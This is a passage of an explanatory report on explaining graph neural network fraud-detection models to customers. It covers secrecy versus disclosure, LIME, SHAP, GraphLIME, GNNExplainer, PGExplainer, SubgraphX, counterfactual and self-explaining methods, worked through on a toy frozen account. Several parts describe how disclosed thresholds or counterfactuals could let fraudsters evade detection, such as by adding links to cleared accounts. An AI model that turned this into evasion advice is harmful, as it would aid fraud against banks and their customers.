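| Age of the account | Wait, or buy an old account | Moderate |
| Years of ordinary salary and rent payments | Build up a history, or take over a real customer's account | High |

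The ranking is approximate, but it shows that information can be harmless or damaging to disclose. Fraudsters can do little with the knowledge that the bank values a long and ordinary payment history, but if they learn that device links expire after 120 days, they can wait for the links to expire.

### Whether secrecy reduces mistakes

Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. A positive value means that secrecy makes the classifier less accurate.

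Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 50, and knows that anyone can add up to 10 points by gaming the system, so it sets the cutoff at 60. If the cutoff is public, applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and get loans, while those below 50 cannot reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes. Now suppose the cutoff is secret and applicants believe it is 58. Those with true scores from 50 to 57 raise their scores only to 58, and those at 58 or 59 do nothing. The lender refuses everyone with a true score from 50 to 59, although they all deserve loans, because their guess was two points too low.

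In experiments with synthetic data and a large set of real loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be large, and that secrecy most harms people with few social connections, because they have fewer other cases to learn from. The price of opacity can also be negative. If the lender had set the bar too low, at 55, publishing it would let in applicants with true scores from 45 to 49. Keeping it secret would keep some of them out if people believed the bar was higher.

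Later work reaches similar results for firms that keep updating their classifiers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies the case where people see only a weighted average of past classifiers. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the guaranteed limit on the firm's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weighting. With γ at 0.9, the limit becomes ten times as high. The limit is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't measure what firms actually lose.

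These results apply only partly to fraud. Openness helps the lender because deserving applicants also respond to the rule in ways the lender can predict, whereas most honest bank customers never think about their fraud score. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that a firm that chooses its classifier partly at random does better to reveal its choice to people who just want a good result, but to hide it from an adversary who is trying to make the classifier fail. A fraud ring that hunts for weaknesses resembles that adversary, while a person who splits payments to stay under a limit is closer to someone who just wants a good result. The research therefore undermines the claim that secrecy always helps, but there is still a reasonable case for keeping some details from organised fraudsters.

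### What the argument justifies withholding

The argument for withholding is strongest for exact weights, thresholds and time limits, because a fraudster could use them to work out how far to alter a signal that is easy to change. An honest customer rarely needs them. For example, A can contest the freeze without knowing that the bank multiplies the average flag by 6.

The case for withholding information is also strong while an investigation is secret. If a bank suspects B but has not yet acted, telling A about the link could warn B. Once the bank has frozen B's account, B already knows, and this reason for withholding the link largely disappears. A bank could therefore delay part of an explanation instead of refusing it permanently, although neither the GDPR nor the CCPA sets a general timetable for this.

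The argument for withholding information is weak when applied to the main reason for a decision. An honest customer like A cannot contest the freeze without knowing that reason, and a fraud ring that loses several accounts on one phone can work out that the phone linked them without the bank's help.

Partial disclosure also has some support in theory. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a model in which a firm releases information about its rule gradually, so that people who deserve to pass can do so while others do not learn enough to cheat. This is hard in practice because a bank that froze an account by mistake does not yet know that its customer is honest, so it gives honest and dishonest customers the same answer.

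## LIME and why it fits graph models badly

A bank has to know why its model froze an account before it can decide which reasons to disclose. Unlike the toy model that froze account A, a real graph neural network (GNN) is too large to work through by hand, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed to explain any classifier and presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited their work by January 2025.

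### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to a model's weights, only the ability to feed it inputs and read the scores. To explain one decision, it builds a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complex model for inputs similar to the one in question:

1. Describe the case in components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the columns in a table.
2. Perturb the case, which means making many altered copies that keep some components and replace others at random.
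3. Run the original model on every copy and record the score.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a surrogate, usually a linear formula, to the weighted copies. Its weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as follows:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the original model and G is the family of allowed surrogates, such as all linear formulas. L measures how badly a surrogate g imitates f near x. Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity, for example the number of components it uses, so a formula with 200 terms loses to a slightly less accurate one with five. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

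L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In these formulas, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which components remain in the copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

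### What LIME does well on a table

Suppose a bank's model blocks a €4,800 payment to a new payee at 3 a.m. from a ten-year-old account. LIME might return +0.30 for the new payee, +0.22 for the hour, +0.06 for the amount and −0.15 for the age of the account. These figures are invented, but the format is typical. The customer learns what counted against her and can reply that the new payee is her landlord. LIME works here because it can change one column without changing the others, and most of the resulting combinations resemble payments the bank has processed.

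LIME can also expose a model that relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier was using words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist. A fraud team could use LIME to find similar accidental patterns in its own data.

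Jain, Kulkarni and Lin (2025), in *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection*, consider LIME too slow for systems that must explain decisions within milliseconds. Speed is a smaller obstacle when a bank answers an access request under the GDPR, because the bank normally has a month to respond. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies.

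A more serious problem is that LIME picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Knab and colleagues list stability among LIME's five main problems and cite many attempts to fix it, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to the random sampling. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) adds that the kernel width and the distance measure are hard to tune. An explanation under the GDPR has to be true, which is a problem for a bank that gets "new payee" as the main reason from one run and "time of day" from the next. The bank should at least repeat the analysis and check that the main reasons stay the same.

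### How SHAP differs

The other common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), starts from a baseline, such as a typical customer's score, and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual score among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the score when that feature is added, across all combinations of the other features.

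Suppose the toy model's two quantities, A's activity a and her neighbours' average flag m, were both columns in a table. Take an account with a = 0 and m = 0 as the baseline, which scores 0.076. Account A scores 0.679, so SHAP has to distribute 0.603:

| | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own activity (a) | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.038 |
| Neighbours' average flag (m) | 0.547 | 0.584 | 0.565 |

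The two shares add up to 0.603. LIME's weights don't add up this way, because they measure how steeply the score changes near the case. A LIME fit on copies very close to A would give slopes of about 0.11 for a and 1.31 for m. Both methods correctly give the neighbours much more weight.

Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for models with many features. Kernel SHAP, a popular approximation, fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input, as LIME does. LIME gives more weight to copies near the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives more weight to copies that isolate a feature, because these reveal more about its effect (Dao, 2023, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*).

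Either method can therefore explain a graph-based decision if the bank has already turned the graph into columns, as Alipay does with its statistics about a person's contacts. A GNN has no column for m and instead calculates such quantities internally from other accounts' data. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that explaining a GNN requires a different family of methods.

### LIME on account A's own data

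An analyst who ran standard LIME on account A's row would change only a, because it is the only quantity in that row. The graph would stay as it is, with m at 0.5. The table compares the model's scores with those of a surrogate fitted to five values of a, with a kernel width of 0.5:

| Activity (a) | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.624 |
| 0.25 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 (actual) | 0.679 | 0.678 |
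| 0.75 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.733 |

The surrogate is score ≈ 0.624 + 0.109a. LIME would report only that A's activity raised her score. But the account would stay frozen at any level of activity, so the only factor reported made no difference to the outcome. The neighbours' contribution is in the constant, 0.624, which a list of feature weights leaves out.

The usual quality check would not reveal the mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies, and here the error never exceeds 0.002 because no copy changes anything that matters. They warned about this kind of failure, giving the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Showing which patches of the picture are present cannot explain that model, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. SHAP would do no better with the same input,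 because it would credit A's activity with 0.057 and leave the remaining 0.622 in the baseline.

*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) trained a GNN to detect fraud on 590,540 transactions and applied Kernel SHAP to the model's last stage. The inputs to that stage are lists of numbers that the GNN has already computed from each transaction and its neighbours. This is efficient, but each number mixes data from many transactions. A customer could not learn from an attribution to the 17th number which device or payment counted against her.

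### Why changing the graph is harder than changing a row

The analyst could instead let LIME change the graph by keeping or removing each of A's four device links. That gives only 16 combinations, so LIME can try them all. Suppose the distance depends on how many links a copy has lost, the kernel width is 1, and an account without links gets an average flag of 0. The links to B and C then receive weights of about +0.27 each, and the links to D and E about −0.19 each. This explanation is much better than the one from A's own row, because it shows that B and C raised the score and D and E lowered it.

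The weights are still unreliable because the links are not independent. The model averages the neighbours' flags, so the effect of one link depends on which others are there:

| Other links present | Score with B | Score without B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E (the real graph) | 0.679 | 0.438 | 0.241 |
| D and E | 0.438 | 0.095 | 0.342 |
| D only | 0.679 | 0.095 | 0.584 |
| C only | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0 |

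A linear surrogate has to give B's link a single weight, although the link's effect ranges from 0 to 0.584. That weight depends on which rows count most. Doubling the kernel width raises it from 0.27 to 0.34, even though the model and the customer stay the same.

In a model with several rounds, removing a link also changes the data of other accounts. In the earlier example, Z's fraud record reached X through Y. Removing the card link between Y and Z does not directly change X or X's phone, but it lowers Y's value after the first round from 0.25 to 0 and X's final value from 0.125 to 0. In a table, changing one customer's row does not change any other row.

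Removing links or nodes can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data, such as a busy five-year-old account with no payments. The model's scores for such graphs may not be meaningful. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem comes from how explanation methods remove a link. Many multiply the data that passes along the link by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. This removes information but also shrinks the total amount of data moving through the network. If a link carries 20% of that total (measured by squared size) and the mask is 0.5, the total falls by at least 15%, and the effect builds up with each round. A lower score may then reflect the loss of the link or just the shrinkage. The distortion appeared even when the researchers kept exactly the links they knew to be the right explanation. Their alternative replaces the data with random noise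 of the same size, and it identified the correct links better than older methods on eight benchmarks.

A model can still classify unfamiliar graphs correctly. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) tested GNNs on randomly assembled molecules, many of them chemically impossible, and the models still recognised simple patterns in 98% to 100% of cases. Strict rules defined these patterns, such as the presence of a boron atom. Fraud has no such rule, so a bank would have to test its own model before relying on its scores for altered graphs.

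LIME also needs a measure of closeness, and graphs have no obvious one. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) says it is "not clear how to define the neighboring regions of the input graph". The graph without B and the graph without D each differ from A's real graph by one link, so counting changed links treats them as equally close, although their scores are 0.438 and 0.852. It would also treat the loss of a shared bank card the same as the loss of a shared café internet address.

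The number of possible copies also grows quickly with the number of links. If every account has ten links, a two-hop neighbourhood can contain 100 of them, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations of kept and removed links. LIME would try perhaps 5,000. A table with 100 columns has just as many combinations, but a small sample is enough if the columns act roughly independently. When the effect of one link depends on the others, LIME may skip the combinations that matter.

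### GraphLIME

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) avoids these problems by not altering the graph. To explain a node's score, it collects the real nodes within a set number of hops of that node and records each one's features and model score. It then looks for features that vary together with the scores.

It does this with a statistical method called HSIC Lasso, which compares similarities between pairs of nodes. For each feature k, it fills a grid K⁽ᵏ⁾ with one number per pair, close to 1 if the two nodes have similar values and close to 0 if they differ a lot. It fills another grid, L, in the same way from the model's scores. After rescaling the grids, it finds the weights β, none of them negative, that minimise:

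½ ‖L − Σₖ βₖ K⁽ᵏ⁾‖² + ρ Σₖ βₖ

The first part measures how badly the weighted feature grids reproduce the score grid. The second part penalizes the use of features, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes the weights of irrelevant and duplicate features to zero, and the features with the largest remaining weights form the explanation. The method can pick up nonlinear relationships. However, since no weight is negative, a customer would learn that the age of her account mattered but not whether it counted for or against her.

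GraphLIME uses the links only to choose the nodes. Its standard version then treats linked and unlinked pairs of nodes alike, and its output is always a list of features. For A, it would have only five nodes to learn from. The most it could return is "activity" or, if the bank stores its fraud findings as a feature, "fraud flag". A would not learn that the problem was two of the accounts that share a device with hers. Huang and colleagues left the graph's structure to future work.

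Toyokuni and Yamada took up that work in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023). Their method can select nodes or edges, but according to *QGraphLIME* (2025) it does so by perturbing the graph, which brings back the difficulties GraphLIME had avoided.

### How LIME-type methods perform on graphs

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on two networks of scientific papers, in which the features are words and the links are citations. They marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed once those features were gone. Simulated users then tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine how many trustworthy predictions they found with how often they were right, for explanations of ten features:

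| Method | Cora dataset, GraphSAGE model | Pubmed dataset, GAT model |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 40.4% | 36.2% |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| LIME | 89.3% | 79.1% |
| GraphLIME | 95.3% | 92.1% |

GraphSAGE and GAT are common types of GNN, and GNNExplainer selects edges as well as features. The test favours LIME and GraphLIME because it covers only features and applies a stricter rule to GNNExplainer, whose users rejected a prediction if the explanation contained a single untrustworthy feature. Another test added ten meaningless features to the data. LIME typically included one to four of them in its explanations, while GraphLIME included almost none.

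GraphLIME did much worse in a test of whether its explanations contain what the model relied on. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, compared seven methods on ten datasets, mostly of molecules or proteins. Their fidelity score amounts to the model's output for the explanation alone minus its output for the graph without the explanation. A negative score means the rest of the graph supported the prediction better than the explanation did. With each of two types of GNN, GraphLIME had negative scores on four of the ten datasets, though with one type it scored 41.3 on a set of molecules, against 1.1 for GNNExplainer.

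The dataset closest to a network of customers describes connections between film actors. GraphLIME scored −4.1 and −10.8 on it, while GNNExplainer scored 14.9 and 11.1. The researchers' own method, which removes groups of links together, scored 53.6 and 48.3. The comparison may be unfair to GraphLIME, because Huang and colleagues designed it to explain predictions about single nodes and this test used predictions about whole graphs.

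Surrogates can work on graphs if they suit the task. Proszewska and colleagues tested explanation methods on 50,000 molecules with known correct explanations. DnX and FastDnX, which train a simpler GNN to imitate the original, had the worst average scores for identifying important atoms. When a molecule lacked the relevant pattern, they correctly highlighted no atoms in only 22% and 12% of cases. PGMExplainer perturbs the features of random nodes and fits a probabilistic network to the results. It avoided false reasons in 98% of cases and had the best average score, although seven of the 13 other methods were better at finding the real reasons. In a fraud team, an invented reason could cast suspicion on an innocent contact. However, the benchmark used molecules of at most about 60 atoms and did not cover scores for single nodes, which a bank needs.

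*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and their co-authors, is a larger comparison, covering about two million explanations across ten tasks. It included only methods that rate both features and edges, among other conditions, which excluded GraphLIME. It measured how often removing items in the order given by an explanation changed the model's output faster than removing them in random order, so guessing would score about 0.5. On node classification, GNNExplainer, which perturbs the input as LIME does, scored 0.90 for features but only 0.54 for edges. Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internal calculations instead, scored 0.94 and 0.87. These results suggest that perturbation can find the important features in a graph model's data and still do little better than chance at finding the important edges.

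LIME did well in a study that changed the model instead of the explanation method. *GDLNN* (2025) describes a classifier that represents a graph by readable patterns, and applies LIME to those patterns. On two datasets, its explanations balanced brevity and fidelity better than those of SubgraphX, which searches a standard GNN's input for important subgraphs. The comparison involves two different classifiers, so it does not isolate LIME's contribution. The approach resembles Alipay's, since both turn the graph into something readable before the final model uses it. A bank that already runs an ordinary GNN would have to replace it to get the same benefit.

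## Explanation methods built for graph models

LIME suits graph models badly because it explains a score by changing one row of data, while a graph model's score also depends on other people's rows. Researchers have therefore built methods that work on the graph itself, and GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and CF-GNNExplainer are among the best known. All of them search a node's neighbourhood for the explanation, because only the nodes and edges there can affect its score. They differ in how they pick out the few that matter, and they would not all produce the same explanation for account A.

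### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented the first general method for explaining any GNN. It looks for a small part of the neighbourhood that is enough, by itself, to make the model reach the same result. They write the goal as follows:

choose S to maximise I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S), with S no larger than K

Y is the model's prediction, and S is the explanation, a subgraph together with the data on its nodes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome has probability 1 and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. I is mutual information, the amount by which the explanation reduces uncertainty about the prediction. The model is already trained, so H(Y) is fixed and the method only has to minimize the second term. K limits the size of the explanation.

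A neighbourhood with M edges contains 2^M subgraphs, too many to try, so GNNExplainer gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values in many small steps. In the version Ying and colleagues use in practice, each step raises the probability of the model's predicted outcome. Penalties keep the total of the mask values low and push each one towards 0 or 1, and at the end the method drops the edges with low values. A second mask selects features. When it hides a feature, the method substitutes values drawn from other nodes rather than zero, because a zero can carry information, as it does for an account that has never received a payment.

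The table applies the edge part to account A, treating the toy model's score as the probability of fraud. The method tries to make the last column as small as possible:

| Links kept | Average flag | Score | −ln(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E (the real graph) | 0.5 | 0.679 | 0.387 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| B only | 1 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| D and E | 0 | 0.095 | 2.350 |

The links to B and C together explain the freeze very well, but the link to B alone explains it equally well, and GNNExplainer's size penalty favours the shorter explanation. Its explanation could therefore include only the link to B. This matters if A has no good answer about B but can show that she never used C's phone, because removing C's link would also have unfrozen her account, and she would not know that C was involved.

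The method must rerun its whole optimisation for every case, which is practical for a bank that answers a few access requests a day but not for one that wants a reason beside each of a million scores. The user must also choose the size of the explanation. Ying and colleagues used the known correct size for artificial graphs and 10 for real ones, but a bank does not know the correct size for its cases. The derivation assumes that the objective is convex, which would mean the optimisation could not get stuck at a second-best answer. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false for neural networks, but they found that the method often reached good explanations anyway.

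The most serious weakness of a mask for a customer is that it has no sign. Dao points out that mutual information shows that a link or feature mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the person.

### PGExplainer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept the same objective but replaced the separate runs with one small neural network that learns to explain many cases. To explain the score of node v, the network rates each edge between two nodes i and j in its neighbourhood:

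ωᵢⱼ = network([zᵢ ; zⱼ ; zᵥ])

Each z is the list of numbers that the GNN has computed for a node by its last round. PGExplainer includes the list for v because the same edge can matter for one account's score and not for another's. In training, PGExplainer drops edges at random, keeping each one with a probability that rises with ω. It then runs the GNN on the remaining graph and adjusts its own network until the GNN's predictions match the original ones.

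Once trained, PGExplainer's network explains a new case in a single pass. Its computation grows with the number of edges, whereas GNNExplainer's grows with the number of edges times the number of steps. In Luo and colleagues' tests, PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster.

PGExplainer is fast, but it rates only edges, on the reasoning that other methods already handle features. It also treats edges as independent, so the chance of keeping one does not depend on which others remain. This assumption fails in A's case, because the effect of B's link depends on which other links are present. PGExplainer requires the lists inside the GNN, so a bank that buys finished scores from a vendor could not run it.

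Luo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their method to find the edges a model depends on and disturb them, and that a readable explanation can make people trust a model more than they should.

### SubgraphX

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer rate edges one by one, so the top-rated edges may not connect to each other. Ying and colleagues expect their explanations to be connected in most cases, because a detached edge cannot carry data to the node in question. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, wanted a guarantee. Their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs:

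1. Start with the node's whole neighbourhood.
2. Remove one node, and keep the largest connected piece that is left.
3. Repeat until the piece is small enough, scoring every piece on the way.
4. Go back to the start and try other removals, favouring those that led to high scores while still testing new ones.
5. Return the small piece with the highest score.

The score is a Shapley value, the measure that SHAP uses for features. SubgraphX counts the whole piece as one player and the nearby nodes as the other players. It then draws random groups S of the other players and averages the difference that the piece makes to the model's output f:

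φ(piece) ≈ average over S of [ f(S with the piece) − f(S) ]

Because the piece joins as a unit, its score reflects the combined effect of its members. In A's case, the piece containing A, B and C has a value of 0.584, and the piece containing only A and B has a value of 0.292. A search limited to three accounts would return the three-account piece, so A would learn about both B and C.

SubgraphX, however, would miss D's effect. Because GNNs react strongly to changes in structure, SubgraphX leaves a node out by setting its features to zero rather than deleting it from the graph. In the toy model, a flag of zero means that the bank investigated the account and found no fraud. Setting D's features to zero therefore changes nothing, and D gets a value of 0, although its clean record held A's score down. Any fraud model that records "no fraud" as a zero would have the same problem.

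The main weakness of SubgraphX is that it is slow. On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, it took 77.8 seconds for each explanation. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Calculating the Shapley values exactly took more than ten hours. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, the method cannot handle large graphs because the number of possible removals grows exponentially. An account with ten links, each leading to an account with ten more, has a neighbourhood about four times the size of the average molecule in that test.

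### CF-GNNExplainer

A subgraph that preserves the result does not tell a customer what would have changed it. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, therefore search for the fewest edges whose deletion flips the prediction. Their method minimises this quantity:

L = L_pred + β × L_dist

L_pred pushes the model away from its original prediction and drops to zero once the prediction has flipped. L_dist is the number of deleted edges, and β sets its weight. Like GNNExplainer, the method gives each edge an adjustable value, but it rounds every value to 0 or 1 before testing the graph, so each edge is either present or absent in the graph the model receives. It records every set of deletions that flips the prediction and returns the smallest, so the user does not have to choose how many edges to delete.

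CF-GNNExplainer's computation grows with the number of steps (500 in Lucic and colleagues' experiments) times the square of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. On three artificial datasets, the method deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, but it found no counterfactual for 7%, 21% and 39% of nodes. The 39% failure rate came from the dataset with the largest neighbourhoods, which averaged about 300 nodes and 1,100 edges. Random deletion always found a counterfactual there, but it removed about 500 edges, too many for a customer to use as an explanation. A bank that relied on CF-GNNExplainer would need a second method for the accounts on which it fails, and these may be the best-connected ones.

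### The counterfactual for account A

A has only four links, so it is possible to check every single deletion by hand:

| Link deleted | Average flag | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.679 | Frozen |
| A and B | 0.333 | 0.438 | Not frozen |
| A and C | 0.333 | 0.438 | Not frozen |
| A and D | 0.667 | 0.852 | Frozen |
| A and E | 0.667 | 0.852 | Frozen |

Deleting one link is enough, but it must be the link to B or the link to C. Either works equally well, so the method's choice between them would be arbitrary. Deleting the link to D makes A look worse, because the bank had cleared D.

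The freeze depends on both the device A shared with B and the fraud finding on B. Neither would count against A without the other, so an explanation of the freeze has to include both. A can confirm or dispute that she shared a device, but she may not know about the finding on B, and the bank may not be free to tell her.

CF-GNNExplainer covers only half of this combination, because it deletes edges and leaves the data on the nodes unchanged. It could show that A would have kept her account if she had not shared a device with B, but not that she would have kept it if the bank had not found fraud on B, although clearing B would have lowered her score even further, to 0.321. If the bank's mistake was in its investigation of B, the method would point A to the wrong thing to contest. Lucic and colleagues planned to add changes to node data later.

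A cannot act on the result either, since she cannot undo a past login. Lucic and colleagues warn that a counterfactual suggests a change but does not guarantee that the person can make it.

Deleting edges also cannot explain a decision based on a missing link, such as freezing an account because no employer has ever paid into it. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the first methods that could add edges were hard to apply outside their original field, and that newer ones learn from the data which edges to add or remove. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that showing what the model would have decided on an extended graph is useful in its own right.

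Counterfactuals that add edges bring a new risk in fraud models, because they can show fraudsters how to avoid detection. If A shared a device with one more account that the bank had cleared, her score would fall to 0.537, and with two more it would fall to 0.438, low enough to unfreeze her account. This counterfactual is true, but a fraudster could act on it by lending her phone to two honest people. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explicitly connects counterfactuals to attacks, using techniques from research on attacking GNNs to find them. Lucic and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since an attack is meant to fool the model and a counterfactual is meant to explain it, but the person who receives the explanation can use it for either.

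### Models that explain themselves

All four methods examine a model after someone else has trained it. Other researchers build the explanation into the model, so that the score and its reasons come out together. A typical self-explaining GNN has two parts, an extractor that selects a subgraph and a classifier that sees only that subgraph:

prediction = classifier(extractor(graph))

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *SEFraud*, applied the idea to fraud at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. They wrote that GNNExplainer is too slow for large graphs, that PGExplainer ignores features such as a customer's balance, and that neither improves the model it explains. SEFraud first gathers information from each account's neighbours in the graph. Two small networks then calculate a weight for every feature and edge, and the final model scores the account on the reweighted graph. Training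 also reverses the weights and penalises the model unless its predictions become much worse, which pushes high weights onto the features and edges that matter to the prediction.

The explanation is ready within milliseconds. Li and colleagues give the example of a user whom the model labels a fraudster because of a flow of funds to another user. The most important features in that case are capital balance, subprime loans and education. The model was also more accurate, with an AUC 8.6% above the next-best model's on one dataset.

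Such an explanation is not necessarily true just because the model used it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, the training of several popular models that classify whole graphs rewards a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that leads to the same label. For A's freeze, that is the link to B alone or the link to C alone.

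That is a weak reason, because if the bank starts from B's link and adds back the links to D and E, the score falls to 0.438 and the freeze disappears. Azzolin and colleagues compare trivial explanations with a stricter kind, called a prime implicant. A prime implicant is a set of links that guarantees the result whichever of the other real links are present, and that would lose this guarantee if any link were removed. A's only prime implicant is the links to B and C together. Prime implicants are more informative, but finding them is intractable in general and they can be very large.

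Azzolin and colleagues also proved that two different models can give identical trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. Suppose one model flags a graph if it contains at least one link, and another flags it only if every node has a link. Any single link is a trivial explanation for both, so an auditor who saw only the explanations could not tell which rule the model used. The first model's explanation can even score zero for faithfulness. If the graph has several links, removing the one named in the explanation does not change the result, so that link was not necessary.

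Trivial explanations and prime implicants coincide when the label depends only on whether a pattern is present. A model that detects a closed loop of payments could therefore explain itself well, but a model like A's, which depends on the proportion of flagged neighbours, could not. Azzolin and colleagues propose pairing a self-explaining GNN with a simple, readable model that handles everything other than patterns. The combination matched or outperformed the usual designs on three artificial and five real datasets.

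Their proofs do not apply directly to SEFraud, which scores single accounts and reweights edges instead of discarding them. But the networks that calculate its weights use data that has already passed along every edge, so an edge with a low weight may still have influenced the score through the weights of other edges.

### How fraud teams use the explanations

Fraud teams want explanations mainly because reviewing flagged cases takes a lot of staff time. eBay's xFraud system runs GNNExplainer on suspicious transactions and shows analysts the resulting subgraph. Dao argues that such a subgraph is often vague and that two people can read it in contradictory ways.

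Dao's own system adds Shapley values to supply the missing information about whether a feature or link raised or lowered the score. It uses synthetic payment data from J.P. Morgan with about 1.5 million transactions, 30,819 of them fraudulent. The analyst sees, side by side, a GNNExplainer subgraph of at most 96 nodes, a chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and a chart of how the score changes when each link is removed. For account A, Shapley values calculated by deleting links would give B and C +0.435 each and D and E −0.143 each. These values add up to 0.584, the links' total contribution, and show that D and E counted in her favour.

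In one of Dao's cases, the model flagged a withdrawal. The subgraph showed that the client had just made several quick payments to accounts in countries such as Gabon. The charts showed that the link to this client and the short time since the last transaction raised the score most. This is a familiar pattern in account takeover, where a criminal moves money out quickly and then withdraws it. The analyst could recognise the pattern and write the case up in plain words, as Dao intended.

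Money-laundering investigators also need to see which way the money went. Many GNNs and explanation methods treat a payment as a link without a direction. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Sun, Li and Dong, 2025) shows that this discards information and can send an investigator after the wrong account. On an artificial network where direction mattered, keeping the direction of each edge raised GNNExplainer's AUC for finding the correct edges from 0.793 to 0.914.

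Shahbazi and colleagues combine GNNExplainer with a method for choosing which cases people should review. Their system labels each transaction "illicit", "normal" or both, and is calibrated to include the correct label about 90% of the time. Transactions with both labels go to an analyst, together with the links that GNNExplainer picked out.

An analyst can work with an imperfect explanation because it is only the start of an investigation. If GNNExplainer names B but not C, the analyst investigating A can find C in the file on the shared devices. She also knows what account takeover looks like, so she can ignore a link that makes no sense. Dao says that often only people with this knowledge can read the output, and that they must settle any conflict between its three parts. Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that current methods mainly help developers find faults in their models.

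A can do none of this, because she has only the explanation. She cannot find a missing link or tell a false reason from a true one. The investigator is looking for evidence of fraud, so a list of the most suspicious links and the names of the people involved suits her. A also needs to know what counted in her favour, such as the two accounts that the bank cleared, and to know when and on which device the bank thinks she met B. A subgraph of account numbers would include neither, and it would expose four other customers.

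## How faithful the explanations of graph fraud models are

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A convincing explanation can fail that requirement. Suppose the bank told A that it froze her account because of a burst of unusual payments, when her own activity added almost nothing to her score. Most investigators would accept that reason, since stolen money often leaves an account in a burst, but A would be defending herself against a reason that had not caused the freeze.

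Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model relied on. The court's wording requires a faithful explanation. Plausibility is easier to test, because a fraud team can ask its investigators whether the reasons make sense to them. Testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with a model that is too large to read. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes telling faithful explanations from merely plausible ones as an unsolved problem.

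### Two fidelity scores

Most researchers test faithfulness by changing the graph and running the model again. They remove the explanation and keep everything else, or they keep the explanation and remove everything else. Each test produces a fidelity score. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual definitions, in which f is the model's score, G is the whole graph and S is the explanation subgraph:

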